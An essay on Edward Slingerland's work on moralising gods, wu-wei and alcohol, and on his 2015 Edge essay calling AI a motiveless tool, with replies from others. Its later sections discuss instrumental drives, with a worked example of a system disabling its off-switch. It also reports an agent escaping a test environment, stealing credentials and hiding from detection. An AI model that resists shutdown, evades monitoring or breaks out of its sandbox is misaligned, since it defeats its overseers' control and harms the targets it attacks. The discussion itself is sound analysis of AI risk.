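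The gaps tended to fall in small early societies, because Seshat's definition of moralising gods required written evidence and these societies rarely had writing. Such gods therefore seemed to arrive with writing or later, when a society was already large. In Seshat's data for Hawaii, they first appear when Europeans came and wrote down the local beliefs, although historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians had believed in punishing gods long before. Across the twelve regions in the main test, Seshat recorded only one known absence of such gods before their first known presence, in China's Middle Yellow River Valley.

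Whitehouse and colleagues had found that social complexity grew faster in the seven centuries before the first recorded moralising god than in the seven centuries after. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by a century, the result reversed. They then removed six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, because Seshat listed the conquerors' population for some conquered regions. In the remaining six, growth before and after did not clearly differ, and the first appearances had to be moved back 300 years for the gods to precede the faster growth.

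This is convincing as a criticism, but much weaker as evidence that the gods came first, because nobody knows whether they were one century older than the records, three, or no older at all. The critics also reran the analysis without the unknown cases and found moralising gods likely even in simple societies. However, nearly all the remaining observations recorded such gods as present, so the model had little data on societies without them. The critics also had a stake in the result. Norenzayan, Henrich and Slingerland were defending their own hypothesis, and six of the fifteen authors declared ties to the Database of Religious History. On the other hand, Quentin Atkinson, the second author, had co-written *Are Big Gods a big deal in the emergence of big groups?* (2014), a commentary on Norenzayan's book.

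Whitehouse and colleagues responded by retracting the *Nature* paper, which removed one piece of evidence against the Big Gods hypothesis. They later published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, using an expanded database. It reports that correcting the errors does not significantly change the main findings, so the retraction did not end the dispute.

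Slingerland thinks part of the problem is also that Seshat records one answer for a whole state. For China's Western Jin dynasty (265–317 CE), Seshat recorded belief in moral punishment after death as absent, although its own notes list Mahayana Buddhism, which teaches such punishment, among the official ideologies. The Database of Religious History has both "yes" and "no" answers for the region in this period, even within Buddhism and Daoism. Smaller units allow for such differences, but they cannot supply evidence from people who left no writing.

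### *Trying Not to Try*

Demanding rituals help believers trust each other. In *Trying Not to Try* (2014), his first book for general readers, Slingerland uses a similar idea to explain why people trust someone in wu-wei. The early Chinese explained this trust by saying that Heaven rewards such a person with *de*, or charismatic power, but Slingerland looks for a psychological explanation.

Deceiving someone usually takes conscious control. A liar must remember the false story, suppress the true one and manage his face and voice. People who act spontaneously show few signs of such effort, so others infer that they are sincere. Spontaneity is therefore a commitment signal, like fasting, and *de* is the trust it earns. This also suggests why visible striving undermines trust, since someone working hard to seem generous probably wants something. Because trust is valuable, people will always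 have reason to fake spontaneity and to watch for others faking it. On this account, the paradox of wu-wei is a lasting problem of social life that would have arisen even without a Chinese theory of Heaven.

Ease is a far from perfect signal of sincerity. A practised swindler can be very relaxed, and an honest person on a first date can be visibly tense. Slingerland's argument requires only that ease and sincerity tend to go together, but ease may also reflect confidence, skill or high status. A talented actor may also be able to fake it with little effort, whereas fasting is an obvious hardship for someone who does not believe.

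Slingerland's favourite illustration of the paradox is Mindball, a game he described on Mindscape. Two players wearing sensors that record their brain waves sit at opposite ends of a table, with a metal ball between them. The more relaxed a player is, the harder the game pushes the ball towards the opponent. Slingerland expected to do well because he was a professor of Chinese philosophy. When he opened his eyes and saw that he was winning, the ball began to roll back. The neuroscientist who ran the exhibit beat him by thinking about a beach holiday.

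Her trick was to approach relaxation indirectly. Slingerland sees Confucian ritual and Daoist meditation as indirect methods too, and found a quicker one in the *Zhuangzi*, where a drunk man falls off a cart and is unhurt because he does not know he is falling. Zhuangzi meant this as an image of a sage "drunk" on Heaven, but it made Slingerland wonder whether cultures had used actual alcohol to relax the mind when conscious effort would fail.

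### *Drunk*

*Drunk* (2021) begins with the fact that people have always known drinking is bad for them. The journalist John Tierney describes the resulting puzzle in a review reprinted in Labaree's *Edward Slingerland on How Drinking Is Essential to Civilization* (2026). A sober society ought to be more productive than its drunken neighbours and eventually conquer them, yet many of the richest societies gave alcohol a central place.

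One standard explanation for why people drink is that alcohol activates a reward system in the brain that evolved for other purposes. Another is that beer was once a useful way to store calories and a safe alternative to dirty water. Slingerland replies that people could have made porridge and boiled their water. The Chinese have drunk tea for thousands of years but have also drunk a great deal of alcohol.

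Slingerland's main argument that the taste for alcohol is not an evolutionary accident is that evolution should have removed such a harmful mistake. He accepts that mistakes that do little harm, such as masturbation, can persist, as Science News' *Our relationship with alcohol is fraught. Ancient customs might inspire a reset* reports. But a mutation that probably arose in southern China about 9,000 years ago, alongside rice farming, makes drinkers flush and feel sick. It affects more than a third of East Asian people. Slingerland argues that if the taste for alcohol were a mistake, this mutation would have spread everywhere.

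That conclusion is premature. A mutation spreads only where its carriers go, and the strength of selection depends on how much people drink. If alcohol did most of its damage after people had raised their children, selection against the taste for it would have been weak. Even if the taste brought benefits, they may not have been the ones Slingerland proposes.

Slingerland attributes these benefits largely to alcohol's effect on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead that supports planning and self-control and does not mature until the mid-twenties. It helps adults pay bills and get to work on time, but he calls it "the deadly enemy of creativity" because it keeps attention on the task and away from remote possibilities. Alcohol reduces its activity for a few hours and also stimulates endorphins and serotonin, which improve mood and help people bond.

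Lower self-control also makes lying harder. *On the functional redundancy of alcohol tolerance in rice societies* describes group drunkenness in Slingerland's account as a "hard-to-fake signal", since a drunk person can hardly keep up a complicated deception. Slingerland says that people who drink together are "cognitively disarming". This extends the argument of *Trying Not to Try*, since a chemical produces the spontaneity that people find hard to achieve by effort. He concludes that "we could not have civilization without intoxication".

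He does not extend this praise to all drinking. For most of history people drank beers and fruit wines of roughly 2 to 6 per cent alcohol, usually in company and under rules. At a Greek symposium, or drinking party, the host watered the wine more heavily as the guests grew rowdier. Spirits contain 35 per cent alcohol or more, and Slingerland compares the change to going from chewing coca leaves to snorting cocaine. He also warns against drinking alone. Young Americans who do so are considerably more likely than social drinkers to have a drinking problem by 35. However, the share of American men aged 19 and 20 who reported drinking alone fell from about 40 per cent in 1977 to 20 per cent in 2010, then rose to almost 25 per cent in 2022.

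### Testing the drunk hypothesis

Václav Hrnčíř, Angela Chira and Russell Gray published the first quantitative cross-cultural test in 2025. According to the Max Planck Society's *Alcohol and the rise of complex societies*, they compared 186 non-industrial societies and used statistical models to separate the effect of alcohol from the effects of agriculture and environmental productivity. About half the societies had traditional alcoholic drinks. Science News puts the difference in political complexity at about a third of a point on a five-point scale, which runs from no formal leaders to centralised, hierarchical government.

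Hrnčíř concluded that getting drunk was probably not the main reason complex societies arose. The result also does not show how alcohol helped, if it did. Rulers in ancient Sumer paid construction workers in beer, which could strengthen a state without making anyone more creative or trusting. Drinking also did not always bring people together. Feasts among the Kaingang of Brazil often involved as much fighting as friendliness.

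Oceania offered another test, because its people had no alcohol before Europeans arrived. Many drank kava, a calming drink made from a root, and Slingerland had suggested that it might have played a similar role. Hrnčíř, Sheehan and colleagues (2026), in *Kava consumption and the rise of sociopolitical complexity in Oceania*, studied 83 societies. Before adjustments, kava-drinking societies scored 0.73 points higher on a five-point scale of political complexity. But neighbouring and related societies tend to resemble each other, and once the researchers allowed for this, the effect shrank and could have been zero. They also modelled how the two traits changed along a family tree of languages, and found no evidence that they had evolved together once distance was taken into account.

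Hrnčíř and colleagues say this challenges the "maximalist version" of the drunk hypothesis. The kava study is a less direct test of Slingerland's mechanism, since kava does not impair thinking as alcohol does, and a drink that leaves the mind clear should not make lying much harder. The researchers also knew only whether a society drank kava, not how much. Gray worked on both tests and had signed the 2021 critique with Slingerland, so these disappointing results did not come from researchers hostile to Slingerland.

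The medical evidence has turned against alcohol. In the 1990s many people believed that a daily glass of red wine was good for them. The World Health Organization now says that no amount of drinking is safe, and a September 2025 study led by the psychiatrist Anya Topiwala linked even light drinking to a higher risk of dementia. Slingerland grants that drinking causes disease, addiction and violence, but suspects that its social benefits outweighed these harms in the past. He suggests that people who choose to drink today follow the older pattern of drinking weak alcohol in company. This would avoid some of the worst harms, though Topiwala's finding applies to light drinkers too. Whether social drinking is worth that risk depends on its benefits today, which a comparison of preindustrial societies cannot measure.

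## The 2015 essay on thinking machines and the replies to it

In January 2015, Slingerland argued that machines have no motives and that people who fear an AI takeover are afraid of the wrong thing. He started from the motives that humans evolved as social primates, as he does in his accounts of religion and drinking.

Slingerland's essay answered the annual question from Edge, the website that John Brockman founded: "What do you think about machines that think?" The Marginalian (2015) puts the number of contributors at 192. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) lists Dennett, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among them. Edge had published Slingerland's talk on wu-wei the previous May.

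Edge's prompt explains the mood of the replies. It is quoted in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to the prompt, the old argument over whether computers can "really" think had given way to one about how to deal with them. The prompt mentioned superintelligence, the subject and title of Bostrom's 2014 book, and Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Edge also asked contributors to consider whether thinking machines would have feelings or expect civil rights, and what they might be thinking about.

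Many contributors thought the alarm was overdone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI were not "even remotely well grounded". Nicholas Carr, who posted his reply on his blog Rough Type, expected machines to keep doing their programmers' bidding. Slingerland agreed, but based his argument on evolution.

### A tool with no wants of its own

Slingerland's essay on Edge, only a few hundred words long, answers the question of what he thinks about machines that think. He begins "Not much", but allows that such machines are useful for showing that thought does not require the mystical extra ingredient that mind-body dualists believe in, a point he credits to Dennett. The rest of the essay deals with why people fear these machines.

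Slingerland compares a very powerful thinking machine to "a really powerful, versatile screwdriver". He says people naturally make the mistake of picturing a much smarter, faster human being, because they themselves are the best comparison they have. Nobody worries that advanced screwdrivers will rise up against their owners. An AI system may become very good at diagnosing diseases or vacuuming a living room, but it doesn't want to do either. People want these things done, and they build the "wants" into the machine.

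Edge asked what machines might be thinking about, and Slingerland replies that the question is a category mistake. In his view, thoughts get their intentionality, or "aboutness", from the goals that drive them. AI systems in themselves have no goals, so they are not thinking about anything.

Slingerland argues that thinking machines have no goals because natural selection did not make them. Natural selection gave people instincts, emotions and drives that helped their ancestors pass on their genes, including desires to win, dominate and control. A machine has no such ancestry, so Slingerland asks why it would want to take over the world and what it would do with the world if it did.

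Slingerland sees no reason in principle why machines could not one day match human intelligence, but he thinks this intelligence would have no direction until people supplied one. He calls the combination of human motivation with superhuman intelligence and speed "scary as hell", but thinks people with powerful AI would be no worse than "smart primates with nuclear weapons", a danger the world has survived so far.

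Most of these premises come from his earlier work. In 2008 he followed Dennett in using AI as evidence for physicalism. That same year he described people's readiness to see wants and beliefs everywhere, which would explain why they imagine AI as a person. The account of human drives is ordinary evolutionary psychology. In 2015 he adds the step from goals to aboutness, which he asserts in a sentence without arguing for it.

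### Can a machine have a goal?

Slingerland's earlier work also weakens the essay's argument. He writes in the essay that machines "just manipulate 0s and 1s". In *What Science Offers the Humanities*, he had rejected this kind of argument when critics used it against physicalism, and had defended explanations based on wants and beliefs as legitimate at their own level. If that is right for brains, then the fact that a computer manipulates 0s and 1s does not by itself show that it has no goals. He had even written that people differ from robots only in complexity.

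The argument therefore depends on where a machine's goals come from. They come from its makers, and Slingerland takes this to mean that they are not really its own. Dennett, his main ally in the essay, had questioned that inference decades earlier. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other robots while its owner sleeps. All its goals derive from the owner's. But Dennett argued that people stand in much the same relation to their genes, which their bodies carry into the future, and that we do not conclude from this that people have no goals.

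Slingerland could answer that people feel their wants and machines do not. This may well be true, and it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether a machine can suffer, but it matters much less for safety. A heat-seeking missile is not thinking about the aircraft it follows, but it is still dangerous to the pilot. The claim about aboutness could therefore be correct without settling whether machines are safe.

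Slingerland notes that AI systems "feel neither empathy nor resentment". Their lack of resentment is reassuring, since it rules out a machine that rebels because it hates being a servant. But they also lack empathy, which is one of the things that stop people from hurting whoever is in their way.

Other contributors to the collection agreed with Slingerland about human motives but were less sure that machines would continue to lack them. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, called intelligence a toolbox for reaching goals and traced the desires for power and self-preservation to primate evolution. He wrote that artificial minds would have the motives of the organisations and people using them, "at least initially". The computer scientist Daniel Hillis thought the machines would be ambitious. He compared them to governments and corporations, which people design to serve the common good but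 which develop their own goals.

Hillis's comparison ought to interest Slingerland, whose own hypothesis about religion relies on unplanned competition between groups. If that hypothesis is right, processes other than selection among organisms can also give a system a direction its makers did not choose. The psychologist Blackmore (2015) took this thought much further in *What to think about machines that think*. Blackmore accepts that human motives evolved, but believes that memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, redesigned those motives, and that a new kind of replicator is now doing the same to digital machinery. This is speculative, and copying alone does not give a program drives.

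### Why a borrowed goal may be enough

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who also wrote for the 2015 collection, had an answer to Slingerland's question about what a machine would do with the world. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it reach another goal. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. Its makers want only good chess, but it can't win games if it is switched off, and more computers would let it search more moves. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*, where a machine whose only purpose is to make paper clips converts everything within reach into paper clips.

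A system does not need to love life to resist being switched off. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of completing its task if nobody interrupts it, and a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If it can disable the switch, that rises to 95 per cent. A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, unless its goal or design gives it a reason not to.

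Slingerland took comfort in the idea that people must supply AI with direction from outside, but the argument about instrumental goals begins by assuming that they have. Russell's essay in the same collection concerns what happens when they supply it badly. He complained that AI researchers took the objective as given and did not treat a wrong objective as the system's fault. He warned that a mismatch between a machine's objective and human values, combined with growing ability, could be dangerous, perhaps even to the survival of the species. Slingerland's fear of "creators and wielders" covers people who use AI to dominate others, but not obviously a well-meaning person who leaves something out of the instructions.

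The argument about instrumental goals applies only to a system that can predict that someone may switch it off, has some means of preventing this, and plans far enough ahead for it to matter. Screwdrivers do not meet these conditions, and neither did the image classifiers of 2015. Many tasks are also too small for seizing resources to be worth the effort. But Slingerland said that machines would remain tools "no matter how good they become", so his claim also covers the very capable machines to which the argument applies.

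Several contributors thought the practical answer was to limit what machines may do. Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, wrote that the danger would depend on how much leeway people gave machines in pursuing the goals they set. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, thought the risk of runaway self-improvement arises when a system can grant autonomy and resources to the new systems it designs. He thought engineers could easily prevent this, since they limit the resources of untested devices every day. On this view AI is safe only as long as those limits hold, whereas Slingerland thought it was safe because it wants nothing.

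### Is training a kind of evolution?

Slingerland assumed that people program the behaviour of AI systems. Developers now produce the leading systems largely by training, repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance. Two other contributors, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, observed in 2015 that programmers could understand each step a machine took and still not understand how billions of steps produced a chess move. Critics of the tool view argue that training can therefore instil aims no one intended.

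Slingerland has written at length about a thinker who would find this easy to accept. For Xunzi, a disposition that came from outside, through training, could still end up as a person's own. (Developers are also spared Xunzi's problem of how to motivate a beginner, since they can adjust a model whether or not it wants to improve.)

The fullest recent defence of a position like Slingerland's is *What Does AI Want?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry. It replies to three biologists and AI scholars who had warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry thinks that much of the debate arises because we happen to use the word "goal" for two different things. In his view, evolved creatures have drives that hold in every situation and belong to a self that strives to preserve itself, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context,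 with no self behind them. He writes that such a system will sit there until the end of time if you ask it nothing.

Boudry argues that training does not turn the second kind of goal into the first, because it does not select for survival. A gene has "interests" in the sense that its future frequency depends on what it does, so a moth with deceptive wing markings can benefit from the deception without knowing what it is doing. But once a company has deployed a language model, the model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives a user. Boudry concludes that "deceptive" models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

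The trio replied that developers can no longer see how complex systems work inside, so they can judge them only by their behaviour. Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders spent thousands of years selecting for behaviour they liked without knowing any genetics. He regards today's AI as fully domesticated in the same way.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that training will produce selfishness for its own sake. It does not rule out instrumental goals, which never depended on selection for survival. If getting around obstacles improves a model's score, training will strengthen whatever in the model does so, and a person who can switch it off can be an obstacle. The dog comparison is also less comforting than Boudry intends. Breeders started with wolves, which already had drives, and breeding has not stopped dogs from biting.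 Language models start with an enormous quantity of human writing, and Boudry himself grants that they can mimic deceptive people, which he calls worrying enough. This also weakens Slingerland's first step, because the comparison with humans, though a poor guide to a chess program, is a better guide to a system that has learned from human writing.

Boudry also discusses a dispute over how to talk about AI. Séb Krier of Google criticised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that advanced AI must come as a single entity with drives of its own. The group answered that researchers use words such as "motivations" for AI because they are "useful and predictive". Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, which was about whether a system's goals are coherent enough to make it one agent. He may be right about Krier, but Slingerland, following Dennett, defended talk of human wants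 and beliefs on the same ground, that it is useful for prediction.

Boudry agrees with his opponents that natural selection in the wild could give AI systems real drives after millions of rounds of copying and competition, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Slingerland's premise that drives come from natural selection implies the same possibility, though he does not mention it.

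### Agents and the screwdriver

Readers of Boudry's essay objected that AI systems no longer just respond to questions. One wrote that agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) already pursue goals over short periods, and that these periods were quickly getting longer. Another cited an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident makes Dietterich's expectation that limits would be easy to enforce look optimistic.

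The length of a task is relevant to the comparison between AI and a screwdriver, though it doesn't show whether an agent wants to finish the task. A person directs every turn of a screwdriver, but can set an agent a long task and leave most of the steps to it. Longer tasks require the system to set more intermediate goals, which were the source of Omohundro's worry. They also make it harder to defend Boudry's description of machine goals as narrow and short-sighted, although a long task is still far from a permanent drive.

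The Hugging Face break-in shows what such steps can look like. According to the second reader, the agent exploited a flaw in a data-processing pipeline and stole credentials. Over a weekend, without human intervention, it moved its command channels from one public service to another and set up a swarm of short-lived environments to avoid detection. The reader called this "functional self-preservation" and thought it required great competence at a task but no malice.

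The case counts against the idea that a system without human drives will do only what people want, because an agent can treat another company's defences as an obstacle without resentment or a wish to dominate. One incident does not show how often agents behave like this.

None of this affects Slingerland's premise about the origin of human motives or his claim that machines feel nothing. The incident does not show that the agent cared about the outcome, and Boudry could describe its behaviour as an imitation of human attackers, but the break-in had the same effect on Hugging Face in either case.

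The evidence also does not refute Slingerland's warning about people who have powerful AI, which others in the collection shared. Ross Anderson, a security engineer, pointed to research suggesting that a handful of Facebook "likes" could reveal whether someone was gay, and Kai Krause, a software designer, worried about the insurers and armed forces that were already buying AI systems. But Slingerland's comparison with nuclear weapons is an odd way to reassure anyone about this danger. Seventy years without a nuclear war is only one case, and it involved a good deal of luck. Governments also guarded the bombs closely in those years rather than treating them as harmless in themselves.

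### Since 2015

Slingerland does not appear to have published another statement on AI. The biography on his website, which covers his posts from 2025–26, lists big data and digital humanities among his fields but no work on AI. He still takes part in public discussions, including a May 2026 seminar with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, listed as a podcast on CastFox. The essay records what he thought in January 2015, before language models and AI agents came into wide use, and he may have changed his mind since.
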